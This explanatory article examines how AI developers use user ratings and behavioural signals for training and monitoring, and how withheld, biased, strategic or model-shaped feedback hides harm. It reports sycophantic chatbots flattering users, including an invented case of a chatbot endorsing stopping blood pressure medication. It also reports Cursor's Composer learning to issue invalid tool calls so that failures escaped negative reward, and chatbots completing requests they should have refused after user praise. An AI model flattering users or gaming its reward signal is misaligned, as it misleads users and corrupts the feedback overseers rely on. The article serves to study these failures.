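# How withheld and distorted user feedback delays the detection of harmful AI behaviour

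## What is user feedback, and what do AI developers use it for?

In AI development, user feedback is anything users do that a developer treats as a judgement of the system. It includes thumbs-up clicks, written complaints, and behaviour not meant as feedback, such as asking the same question twice. Companies that run chatbots and coding assistants, most of which rely on large language models (LLMs), use this feedback to train later versions of the model and to look for signs of problems in the current one.

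In an invented example, a man with high blood pressure asks a chatbot whether he can stop taking his tablets, because his readings have been normal for two months. The chatbot warmly replies that stopping sounds reasonable and that he should be proud of knowing his own body so well. But his readings are normal because he takes the tablets. He types "thank you, that's a relief" and presses thumbs-up. After he stops taking them, his blood pressure rises again over the next few weeks, but he cannot feel it and never goes back to complain.

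His thumbs-up goes into a store of training data and into the figures staff use to judge how the chatbot is doing. Real companies reserve the right to use ratings in both ways. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, keeps the whole conversation around a rating for up to five years and may use it to analyse how well the service works and to train models, according to its page *Is my data used for model training?*. Under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on the entire conversation when a ChatGPT user rates an answer, even if that user has opted out of training.

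### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a judgement that a user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-down or a bug report. Its meaning is fairly plain, but there is very little of it. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found that programmers using the coding assistant Cider Chat rated about 0.6% of turns. The design of feedback tools may be part of the reason. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examined 32 products that ask for feedback and found that the tools were often hard to discover and used unclear terms.

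Implicit feedback is user behaviour that the developer interprets as a judgement. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the examples of time spent on a page, closing a tab and repeating a question. A user's next message can also be implicit feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts such messages into praise and four kinds of dissatisfaction: the user rephrases the request, points out an error, points out and corrects an error, or asks for something missing. Remarks such as "that's wrong" are close to explicit feedback because the user is deliberately stating a judgement. The paper counts them as implicit, which makes sense because the user is talking to the chatbot and the developer later turns the remark into a rating.

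Implicit feedback is plentiful but hard to interpret. In the Cider Chat study, the researchers could look for signs of satisfaction in about 67% of conversations, while users gave a thumbs rating in 2%. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a small model learns from its users' reactions, and a second model screens each reaction before scoring it. The screening instructions rule out silence, sarcasm, hedging and thanks for the effort rather than the result, because none of these is a clear verdict. Such a screen would probably not help with the man and his tablets, because his thanks are clear but he is mistaken.

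There is good evidence that users know things the model does not. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, asked models to revise faulty answers with and without the user's comment. On real conversations, the larger of two models fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the comment and 70% without it, and the smaller one in 53% and 26%. These exact figures are doubtful because another model decided what counted as fixed, and human annotators agreed with it only weakly. A second test, which used planted errors and simulated comments, is more reliable because humans agreed with the automatic verdicts far more often. In that test, the comments raised the larger model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the smaller one's from 43% to 78%. The researchers had filtered out praise, so the results support listening to complaints but leave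 open how far a developer should trust a thumbs-up.

### The training route

When developers use feedback for training, they turn it into a dataset or a score. The classic dataset is preference data, which records which of two or more responses a person preferred. Companies pay people to make these comparisons, and some also show ordinary users two answers side by side and ask them to choose. Lambert notes that whether a company trains on those choices or only uses them to compare versions depends on the product.

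Developers use preference data to train a reward model, which predicts how people would judge a response and gives the prediction as a single score. During reinforcement learning, the language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. If response A has score a and response B has score b, then

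P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Suppose the reward model gives the agreeable reply about the tablets a score of 1.5, and 0.5 to a cautious reply that tells the man to ring his doctor first. The difference is 1, and the formula gives 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 people in 100 would choose the agreeable reply. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same result, because only the difference matters.

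Training starts from the choices people made and adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit those choices. If nine people in ten pick the agreeable reply, the gap between the two replies' scores moves towards 2.2, the natural logarithm of nine. Whether a reply is true or safe affects its score only to the extent that the people choosing noticed.

A thumbs-up rates one answer without comparing it to another, so it does not fit the formula directly. Developers can turn such ratings into a separate reward signal, which is a score that training pushes a model to increase. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a mixture of these signals, covering correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The weight on each signal affects the resulting model. OpenAI added thumbs data as a new signal in a ChatGPT update, which it withdrew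 in April 2025 because the updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger.

The company behind the code editor Cursor has shortened this route to a few hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company turns live users' reactions to its coding model, Composer, into rewards, and releases a new version as often as every five hours after checking it against a set of tests.

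### The monitoring route

Testing before release cannot find every problem. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) explain that most such tests take place in controlled settings that leave out the variety of real use, and that the same input can produce different outputs on different occasions. They therefore want developers to keep measuring a system once it is in use and to use the findings to improve its design. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data throughout a system's lifetime. Frik and colleagues argue that user feedback could help to meet such requirements, but they found no official standard for how to gather it.

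Company staff track feedback on dashboards, which are running charts of figures such as the share of positive ratings, and sort written complaints into queues. Before a full release, they often run an A/B test, which gives a new version to randomly chosen users and compares them with users of the old one. In these tests, OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. When Jackson and colleagues tested a new version of Composer this way, the rate at which its edits stayed in users' code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. If the figures or complaints get worse after release, the company can roll back to the earlier version.

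User complaints can lead a developer to reverse a change. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, its coding tool, to make it faster. Users reported that the tool felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change in April. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company thanked the people who sent reports or posted reproducible examples for making it possible to find this and two other faults. It also said that staff at first struggled to tell the reports from "normal variation in user feedback", and that its own tests did not initially reproduce the problems.

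Automatic graders can't fully replace users. In the planted-error test, Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected the cases where the larger model repaired the answer only when it had the comment. An LLM judge that compared the revisions made with and without the comment preferred the repaired one just 55% of the time, so it often missed the same errors the model had missed without the user's help.

### How one false signal damages both routes

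When used for training, the man's thumbs-up makes a similar reply more likely for the next person who wants to stop a medicine. When used for monitoring, the same click counts as a satisfied customer. In an A/B test, it would count in favour of releasing the version that produced the reply. If the company had trained on doctors' gradings and monitored through user feedback, comparing the two might have revealed an error in one of them. Because the company uses user feedback for both, its monitoring contains the same error as the training it is meant to check.

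The overall share of positive ratings can also hide harm that is concentrated in a few conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that 75.7% of Claude's thumbs ratings were positive in October 2024 and 73.4% in November. Suppose the share is 75%, and a new version then gives dangerous medical reassurance in 1% of rated conversations, with 90% of those users approving. The overall share would rise to 75.15%. Nobody would notice, since Claude's figure moved by more than two points between two ordinary months, and anybody who did would take it for good news. Even if every one of those users pressed thumbs-down, the share would fall only to 74.25%.

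Training does not dilute feedback on one topic in this way, because it adjusts the model's replies to particular kinds of question. If 90% of the feedback on replies about stopping medicines is approving, the next version generates more of these replies, which collect more approval. The average on a dashboard that also covers recipes, homework and computer code barely changes. Staff could catch the problem by splitting the figures by topic or reading the conversations, but no complaint has given them a reason to look at that topic.

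### Four ways feedback becomes corrupted

Withheld feedback never arrives. A user follows bad advice, comes to harm, closes the app and tells no one.

Biased feedback is given honestly but leans in one direction, either because the people who rate differ from those who don't or because people judge an answer by the wrong quality. For instance, users choose whether to press Claude's thumbs buttons, and *Who's in Charge?* cautions that the conversations they rate may differ from typical ones.

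Users give strategic feedback to get something out of the system, whatever they think of the answer. Liu and colleagues found users who praised a chatbot to coax it into harmful tasks. A developer who treated that praise as a sign of quality in training would teach the model to comply with such requests. Researchers call it feedback poisoning when someone deliberately gives false ratings to change what a model learns.

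Feedback shaped by the model is feedback that the system's own behaviour has altered. Jackson and colleagues report an example from the training of Cursor's model Composer. The developers used to discard training examples in which the model had issued an invalid tool call, meaning a garbled command to read a file or run a program. Training then favoured issuing invalid calls on tasks the model was likely to fail, because those failures never earned a negative reward. The developers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

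These faults can occur together. The Composer case also involves withheld feedback, because the model's behaviour removed the examples that would have counted against it. The case of the man with the tablets combines three of the four faults, because flattery helped to produce his rating, he judged the reply by how reassuring it was, and he never reported what happened afterwards. Fixing one fault can leave the others in place. If the company persuaded ten times as many users to rate their answers, it would hear from more of the people who now stay silent, but it would also collect more thumbs-ups from people who were pleased with bad advice.

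## Who gives feedback, and how far from the truth is their average?

Users rate only a small share of their conversations with a chatbot, and they choose which ones. Those who give ratings may differ from other users in what they use the chatbot for and in how pleased they are with it. The resulting error in the average rating is called selection bias. The small share would matter little if the rated conversations were picked at random. A poll of 1,000 randomly chosen people can estimate the opinion of a whole country to within about three percentage points.

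### How few users rate, and which ones

In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) searched 40,000 sessions with a widely used Chinese AI assistant for signs that users were unhappy. Users pressed the dislike button 65 times, which is 0.16% of the number of sessions.

| Sign of dissatisfaction | Times found |
|---|---|
| Repeated the same request | 10,337 |
| Reworded the request | 4,773 |
| Moved on too fast to have read the answer | 756 |
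| Complained in the chat | 199 |
| Brushed the answer aside | 187 |
| Pressed dislike | 65 |

There were 250 other signs of trouble for every dislike. Users were three times as likely to complain to the chatbot in words as to press the dislike button.

The counts are rough. Software flagged a repeat when a message closely resembled the one before it. It flagged a user for moving on too fast when the next message came both within 30 seconds and in less than 0.15 seconds per character of the answer. A language model then checked the flagged cases. Some people who repeat a request probably want another version of a good answer. But even if only half of the 15,110 repeated or reworded requests came from unhappy users, those requests would still outnumber dislikes by more than 100 to 1.

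These sessions are a poor guide to how often users report serious harm, because the users volunteered to share their logs and the researchers removed conversations with sexual, violent or otherwise harmful content before counting anything.

Praise is just as scarce. Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can hold a finger on a message to leave a heart, which the company calls a Love Reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get one. The hearts are concentrated in chats where users bond with the AI, ask for recommendations or want help with personal writing, and people often leave one as a warm way to end a conversation. Somebody who gets excellent help with a tax form is unlikely to leave one.

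Companies rarely publish who their raters are, so outside researchers have to survey users. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Daily users were more likely than others to have pressed the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to have written comments, though both links were weak. The 152 people who had written comments mostly wanted to contribute to AI development, comment on their own use of the tool or report a bug. Raising a social or ethical concern was the least common motive listed. Among 78 respondents who had never given feedback through the interface, the most common reason was that they didn't know they could.

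Cooper and Zafiroglu recruited through their own networks, user forums and a paid survey site, and they warn that their sample doesn't represent ChatGPT's users. They also noticed that users could not change a rating once they had given it, which matters when harm appears late. Under that design, the man who stopped taking his blood pressure tablets could not have withdrawn his thumbs-up, even if he had later understood what went wrong.

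### Ratings that are missing not at random

Bias is hardest to correct when the quality of an answer affects whether anyone rates it. Statisticians call the absent ratings "missing not at random".

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 conversations and 900,000 of them are good. Satisfied users rate 0.5% of the time and dissatisfied users rate 5% of the time, because people are more inclined to speak up when something has gone wrong. The company receives 4,500 thumbs-up (0.5% of 900,000) and 5,000 thumbs-down (5% of 100,000). Its dashboard shows that 47% of ratings are positive, although 90% of the conversations were good.

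Dividing the thumbs-up by all ratings gives the naive estimator. It measures the quality of the rated conversations, and the company wants to know the quality of all of them. The relation between the two is simplest in odds, meaning the number of good conversations for each bad one:

odds among ratings = true odds × (rate at which satisfied users respond / rate at which dissatisfied users respond)

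Here satisfied users outnumber dissatisfied users 9 to 1 but are a tenth as likely to respond, so the ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down is 0.9 to 1. Collecting more ratings doesn't correct this. If both groups rated ten times as often, the company would have 45,000 thumbs-up and 50,000 thumbs-down, and the average would look more trustworthy but still be 47%.

A company that knew both response rates could undo the damage by dividing each count by its rate, since 4,500 / 0.005 = 900,000 and 5,000 / 0.05 = 100,000. But the company sees only the two counts and the total, and many different products would produce the same ones:

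| True share of good conversations | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate |
|---|---|---|
| 47% | 0.95% | 0.95% |
| 75% | 0.60% | 2% |
| 90% | 0.50% | 5% |
| 98% | 0.46% | 25% |

Now suppose that 10,000 of the 900,000 "good" conversations were harmful but the users liked them, as people sometimes do. At a response rate of 0.5%, these users gave 50 of the 4,500 thumbs-up. The true share of good conversations is now 89%, but the ratings are the same as before. Even a company that knew both response rates exactly would scale those 50 thumbs-up to 10,000 satisfied users and report 90%. Reweighting corrects for users who don't rate, but not for users who give a harmful conversation a thumbs-up.

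It isn't certain that unhappy users are more likely to leave ratings than happy ones. Claude's ratings were about 75% positive in late 2024, and *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found 86% thumbs-up in a sample of roughly 60,000 rated ChatGPT messages. If dissatisfied users were ten times as likely to rate, that 86% would mean that about 98% of conversations went well. If satisfied users were twice as likely to rate, it would mean about 75%. The ratings alone can't show which figure is closer to the truth. The sample also included only ratings after which the user sent another message, so it left out anyone who pressed thumbs-down and left.

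### Correcting the average topic by topic

Part of the bias comes from the subjects people talk about, and companies can remove that part. Pollsters correct for age and region with a standard method called post-stratification. If young people make up 20% of the population but only 10% of respondents, the pollster averages their answers separately and gives that average a weight of 20%. Two researchers at Cisco, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), adapt this method to chatbot ratings in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*.

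The company starts by sorting all its conversations into topics, whether or not anybody rated them. For each topic c it counts the conversations (n_c), the ratings (m_c) and the thumbs-up (y_c). The share of thumbs-up within the topic, y_c / m_c, serves as an estimate of the topic's quality. The company then weights each topic by its share of all N conversations:

estimated quality = sum over topics of (n_c / N) × (y_c / m_c)

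Suppose programmers have 200,000 of 1,000,000 conversations, 60% of their conversations go well, and they rate 4% of them. Everyone else has the other 800,000, of which 95% go well and 0.5% are rated. The company gets 8,000 ratings from programmers, 4,800 of them positive, and 4,000 from the others, 3,800 of them positive. Averaging all the ratings together gives 8,600 out of 12,000, or 72%. Weighting each group by its share of conversations gives 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 95% = 88%, the true share of conversations that went well.

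The answer is right because, in this example, happy and unhappy programmers are equally likely to rate. In symbols, the method needs

P(rated | quality, topic) = P(rated | topic)

so that within a topic, the fact that somebody rated a conversation carries no information about whether it was good. Statisticians, rather confusingly, call ratings that meet this condition "missing at random", even though the topic affects them. Morandi and Viswanathan give the example of a "password reset" topic in which frustrated users respond more readily than satisfied ones. The topic's own percentage is then too low, and giving it the proper weight doesn't repair it. If all the conversations in the 90% example belonged to one topic, the formula would return 47% again.

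### Testing the correction against a known truth

To measure how well such corrections work, Morandi and Viswanathan needed answers whose true quality they knew. They took 20,000 answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that includes GPT-4's grades out of ten, and counted a grade of seven or more as good. By that standard, 62% were good. They used clustering software to sort the questions into 18 topics and dropped the answers that fitted none, which were nearly half. In each topic, simulated satisfied users rated between 2% and 12% of the time, and dissatisfied users rated more often by a factor that varied by topic. They ran the simulation with four different ceilings on that factor.

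The table gives the distance between each estimate and the truth, in percentage points. The last column adds assumptions about how often users respond.

| Most that dissatisfied users out-rate satisfied ones | Naive average | Weighted by topic | With assumed response rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely to rate | 2.5 | 0.8 | 12.5 |
| 3 times | 18 | 13 | 4.4 |
| 10 times | 36 | 26 | 7.7 |
| 30 times | 43 | 33 | 12.9 |

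The paper's abstract gives the naive average's error as 25 to 43 points, but the 25 looks like a mistake, since the full results give 2.5. With a ceiling of ten, the naive average was 26% for a system whose true quality was 62%.

Weighting by topic removed only about a quarter of that error. More elaborate models did no better unless they had outside information. With a ceiling of ten, the four models without it missed by 22 to 33 points, and not all in the same direction, since one estimated the quality at 85%. The cause is the same as in the table of different products that all give the same dashboard. For each topic, a company has two useful counts (the ratings and the thumbs-up) but three unknowns (the quality and the two response rates), so it can't determine all three from the counts alone.

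Morandi and Viswanathan got around this by giving the model a starting assumption that satisfied users respond about 7% of the time and dissatisfied users about 2.5 times as often, with wide uncertainty around both numbers. They gave it no information about quality. The errors then stayed between 4 and 13 points in all four settings. But when satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to respond, this model was much worse than the naive average, because it corrected for a bias that wasn't there.

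The estimates were also imprecise. The researchers repeated the ten-times setting with 50 new sets of simulated raters, and the model's 95% range contained the true figure every time, but the range was typically about 40 points wide. A company that knew only that its quality lay between 38% and 72%, as in the main run, could not detect a five-point fall. Weighting by topic alone gave a range about six points wide, which missed the true figure in all 50 runs.

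### Where the outside knowledge comes from

The weakest part of the method is how a real company would get those response rates. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest taking them from its dashboard, but a dashboard shows only the number of thumbs-up per conversation, which depends on both the quality and the response rate. To separate the two, the company has to guess the quality, and they suggest guessing 50%.

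In the example of 1,000,000 conversations, a company using this method would divide 5,000 thumbs-down by 4,500 thumbs-up and conclude that dissatisfied users are about 1.1 times as likely to respond. They are actually 10 times as likely. Putting 1.1 back into the odds formula gives a quality of 50%, which is the number the company guessed.

Morandi and Viswanathan deny that their procedure is circular. They argue that any true quality between 30% and 70% leads to starting values well within the margin they allow, and they consider this range wider than is reasonable for any commercial product. Yet the one production system they describe in their introduction had a reported quality of 83%, which is outside that range. The conditions of their test also favoured the method. The true quality was 62%, not far from the guess, and the assumed response rate of 7% is exactly the middle of the 2% to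 12% range from which the simulation drew. So the experiment is good evidence that rough knowledge of response rates is enough to improve the estimate a lot, but it is doubtful that companies can get that knowledge from a dashboard. A random sample of conversations graded by people, which Morandi and Viswanathan recommend as a check, would be a sounder source.

The ratings can't reveal a bad correction either. Weighting by topic predicted the simulated ratings almost as well as the better model did, but its estimate of true quality was off by 26 points. The same caution applies to a result from Meta. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on Love Reactions and found that its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in real hearts across ten versions of the chatbot. The model forecast hearts very well, but this doesn't show whether the hearts went to the best answers.

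The Cisco simulation could not include harmful answers that users like, because its simulated users always rated truthfully and gave a thumbs-up only to good answers. In the ten-times setting, they also rated about 17% of answers, whereas real users often rate fewer than 1%. At that lower rate, many topics would have almost no ratings.

Morandi and Viswanathan say that ratings of a real product averaged 34% when its true quality was 83%. They cite Gupta and Morandi (2025), *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization*. This is a defensive publication, which describes an invention publicly so that nobody else can patent it. Morandi co-wrote both documents, and Morandi and Viswanathan acknowledge that the earlier one had no public, reproducible experiment. The gap is possible, but if topics played no part, dissatisfied users would have to respond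 about nine and a half times as often as satisfied ones. This is one figure from the people who propose the remedy, and it shouldn't be taken as typical of chatbots.

### Using behaviour instead of ratings

Implicit feedback comes from every user, including those who never press a feedback button, but it has a selection bias of its own because users differ in how they behave when they are satisfied.

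The simplest mistake is to treat missing feedback as disapproval. Han and colleagues labelled each Meta AI message 1 if it got a heart and 0 if it didn't, so good answers that nobody marked got the same label as bad ones. The reward model they trained on these labels sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users seldom give a refusal a heart. Filtering out such examples with a safety classifier helped only marginally, and the team relied on a separate safety score to counteract the bias.

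Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, try to work out what silence means in each case, using copying as their example. A user copies an answer only if it satisfied them and they are in a situation where they would copy a good answer. Uncopied answers therefore come from three kinds of user who look identical in the logs: those who were satisfied but had no reason to copy, those who would have copied a better answer, and those who were dissatisfied and wouldn't have copied any answer.

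Let q be the chance that a user is satisfied, and t the chance that they would copy a good answer. The chance that somebody who didn't copy was satisfied anyway is

q(1 − t) / (1 − qt)

Suppose answers satisfy the user 80% of the time (q) in two settings. People looking up facts for a document often copy the answer, so let t, the chance that a satisfied user copies, be 70%. An uncopied answer then has a 55% chance of having satisfied the user, so silence is a fairly bad sign. In casual chat t may be only 5%, and an uncopied answer still has a 79% chance of having satisfied the user, so silence is almost no evidence of dissatisfaction. A reward model that treated silence the same way in both settings would learn to score casual conversation too low.

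Wang and colleagues train two predictors together, one for q and one for t. Each uncopied answer counts partly as a success and partly as a failure, in proportion to the current estimates, and the training repeats as the estimates improve. They prove that the result is unbiased if those proportions are right. This is a strong assumption because the logs contain only the product of q and t. A copying rate of 56% could mean that 80% of users were satisfied and 70% of those copied, or the other way round, and the method must distinguish these cases using patterns in the text. They report that it learns accurate reward models, but they tested it on copying simulated from datasets with explicit judgements. The formula also doesn't account for users who copy bad answers, and Hong and colleagues point out that people share responses to complain about them as well as to recommend them.

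Other researchers have looked for signals that people give without deciding to. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements and, through webcams, the gaze of 59 paid workers as they questioned chatbots. Reward models given only the text predicted which of two responses a worker preferred about 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Adding the recorded behaviour raised this to 64%. Mouse movements helped more than gaze, partly because people have to scroll through long answers. If a company recorded such data from everyone, it would also have a signal from the majority of users, who don't give feedback. But the method still predicts preference, and the workers chose from topics the researchers had selected as ones they had probably heard of but didn't know well, so they couldn't easily tell a pleasant answer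 from a correct one.

### What users write next

People find it hard to tell from a user's next message whether the user was satisfied with an answer. Chatterji and colleagues used an automatic classifier to make this judgement for ChatGPT users. When human annotators tried the same task, their agreement scored 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifier's agreement with the human majority was 0.14. After a thumbs-up, the classifier was 9.5 times as likely to label the next message satisfied as dissatisfied. After a thumbs-down, it was about equally likely to choose either label, evidently because many people carry on politely after marking an answer as bad.

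Training on such messages gives mixed results. Liu and colleagues trained two small models towards responses that users had praised and away from those they had criticised. One model's score on WildBench, a set of long and complex real requests, fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with one set of training conversations and to 24.3 with another. The other model improved with one set and barely changed with the other.

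Liu and colleagues also tried using the content of the complaints. They had a stronger model rewrite the criticised answers, once from the original request alone and once with the user's complaint added, and then trained the small models on each set of rewrites. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions written by people, including the complaints helped in three of four comparisons. On WildBench it hurt in all four, and in the worst case the score was 31.8, compared with 51.7 without the complaints. They suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, so a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes follows them less closely.

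This is consistent with the finding that a user's comment helps a model repair the answer it refers to. Learning from comments in training is harder, because the model has to learn something from one user's complaint that holds for other people. Some of the noise also came from GPT-4o-mini, which picked out the feedback. In conversations that people had annotated in full, it missed almost two thirds of the feedback messages. About four in ten of the messages it flagged weren't feedback.

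Praise was the more worrying signal. Liu and colleagues found that, apart from the users who praised a chatbot to coax it into harmful tasks, praise followed requests that were slightly more toxic than average. They also found that users tended to give praise when the model had answered a request it should have refused.

### Users who leave

Users have to send another message to reword a request, repeat it or complain. In a sample of 2,000 complaints, Hong and colleagues found that more than 83% of conversations ended immediately after the assistant replied poorly to the complaint. Without the same figure for good replies, it's unclear how many of these users left because of the reply. Either way, scoring each answer by the user's next message leaves these final replies unscored.

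Some dissatisfied users stop using the chatbot. Han and colleagues compared new Meta AI users' first-day reactions with whether they were still active in their second week. An increase of ten percentage points in a user's share of thumbs-down was associated with 7% lower odds of staying, and the same increase in the share of thumbs-up with 5% higher odds. These are correlations, and fairly small ones, but losses of this kind can distort the average. If 200 of 1,000 users get bad answers and half of those 200 give up within a month, the dissatisfied share of the remaining 900 users falls from 20% to 11%, although the chatbot is exactly as bad as before. A manager who saw only the satisfaction figures would think that it had improved, and would take longer to find the fault.

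A company can count the users who leave, and an A/B test can show whether a new version drives more people away. It is harder to find out why a user left, because people also stop using a chatbot when a project ends or a competitor is cheaper. Han and colleagues caution that long-term signals such as retention are much harder to model than reactions to a single message. Counting departures also misses users who like the harmful answers they get, since they have no reason to leave.

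## Why do people approve of answers that harm them?

People may approve of a harmful answer because it is pleasant to hear, because they cannot check it, or because they rate it before the harm has happened. All three applied to the man with the blood pressure tablets. Even if he had taken a reading just before pressing thumbs-up, it would have been normal.

The three causes need different remedies. A doctor reading the conversation that day would have seen the mistake. Asking the man for a second rating a month later would have helped only if he had measured his blood pressure in the meantime. A less flattering chatbot might still have given him the same bad advice.

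### Agreement is pleasant

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on people who consult an AI about a quarrel. In one, 804 people each read one of four disputes from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose disputes in which the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong but GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had taken the writer's side. Participants imagined being the writer and read either GPT-4o's supportive reply or a rewritten one that agreed with the forum.

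In the other experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. The table compares people who got the supportive AI with those who got the critical one.

| Average answer, supportive AI against critical AI | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
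|---|---|---|
| Quality of the responses | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Trust in the model's competence | 6% higher | 8% higher |
| Trust in the model's integrity | 6% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using it again | 13% higher | 13% higher |
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 28% lower | 10% lower |

The quality gap is only about half a point on a seven-point scale, but even a small margin is enough to steer training.

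Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the work in *Science* under the same title, with a third experiment on 801 people. These participants read the same kind of replies, but the researchers told some of them that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants again rated the supportive replies higher, and the advantage in quality ranged from 9% to 15% across all three experiments. Participants thought less of a reply when they believed an AI had written it, but the reply swayed their view of the dispute just as much.

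These experiments had no neutral AI because, Cheng and colleagues explain, readers often took "neutral" replies for approval. Every participant got a reply that either took their side or condemned them, so the gap in ratings could come from dislike of criticism as much as from enjoyment of support. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault, and the critical model was instructed to disapprove of whatever the participant had done. The supportive AI clearly worsened people's judgement in the imagined disputes, where the forum's verdict gives an outside standard. It also changed their judgement in the live chats, but it is less certain that the change was for the worse.

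In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral AI. Language models tend to agree with users even without instructions to do so, so the researchers used a second step to remove approving language from its replies. In one of their studies, 500 people had a short conversation with each of three unlabelled AIs (sycophantic, neutral and challenging) and then chose which one to keep talking to. They chose the sycophantic AI 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

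So people do like agreement for its own sake, though nearly half chose something else. The evidence that sycophancy damages judgement held up less well. In a further study of 1,099 people discussing conflicts, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with a sycophantic AI did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral AI did. Cheng and colleagues asked different questions, so the results don't contradict each other outright. But part of the gap in the earlier experiments may have come from the critical AI changing people's minds.

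A newer experiment also found that disagreeing with users can lower their approval of a model. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They told an "objective" version to weigh claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. They told two other versions to be sycophantic, one mildly and one strongly, and gave the fourth no special instructions.

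Participants rated the objective version 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the strongly sycophantic one 4.47, and they were least satisfied with the objective version. The two sycophantic versions did no better than the one without instructions, which already agreed with users most of the time. In a separate test, a simulated user kept pressing each version to accept a wrong answer. The objective version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, the uninstructed one 60%, and the strongly sycophantic one 9%.

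Participants never saw those test questions, so they did not knowingly prefer wrong answers. Naveed and Fain also note that their instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as its willingness to agree, and people may have rated the objective version lower for being cold. Even so, the ratings did not distinguish an assistant that abandoned nearly all its correct answers from one that kept most of them.

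*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) tested replies at five levels, from critical to "hyper-sycophantic". People recognised the increasing sycophancy, but their trust did not rise with it, and in most conditions they found the two most flattering levels less warm. Approval is probably a less reliable signal when the flattery is mild enough to be mistaken for an honest opinion.

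### The user cannot check the answer

In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, some participants praised the sycophantic AI for being "objective", "fair" or free from bias. People who had talked to it mentioned objectivity about as often as those who had talked to the critical AI. An example in a Stanford article (2026) helps to explain why. A user asked whether they were wrong to have pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model answered that the actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire to understand" the relationship, without saying that the user was right. This sounds like analysis, so somebody looking for an outside opinion would reasonably think they had received one.

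In the third experiment, the sycophantic reply also had a stronger effect on participants who saw its source as more objective. They felt more in the right and less inclined to make amends.

A user can't test advice about a quarrel the way a programmer can test code by running it. The AI has heard only the user's side, and the other person isn't in the conversation to correct it. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, so users got little help in seeing what they had left out.

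### The harm comes after the rating

Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some used no AI, and the rest had 12 conversations about personal matters with an AI that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging. The researchers chose topics on which easy approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. In session after session, people who talked to the sycophantic AI found the conversation more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to act on the advice than people who talked to the neutral AI.

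Over the three weeks, they were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, scoring 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference is small, the researchers treated the measure as exploratory, and the participants did not spend less time with other people. But a rating button would miss this effect, because it appeared outside the conversations and people who feel slightly less satisfied with their friends have little reason to blame a chatbot.

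The same participants became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the AI as to friends and family. If that lasted, they would lose one of the most common ways to find out that advice is bad, which is mentioning it to someone who disagrees.

### Looking for harm in 1.5 million conversations

The evidence from real use comes from *Who's in Charge?*, a paper by researchers at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group. The paper defines a conversation as disempowering if it moves a person towards false beliefs (reality distortion), value judgements that aren't really theirs (value judgement distortion), or actions that conflict with their values (action distortion). It mostly measures the potential for these harms, because a transcript seldom shows what somebody truly values or does next.

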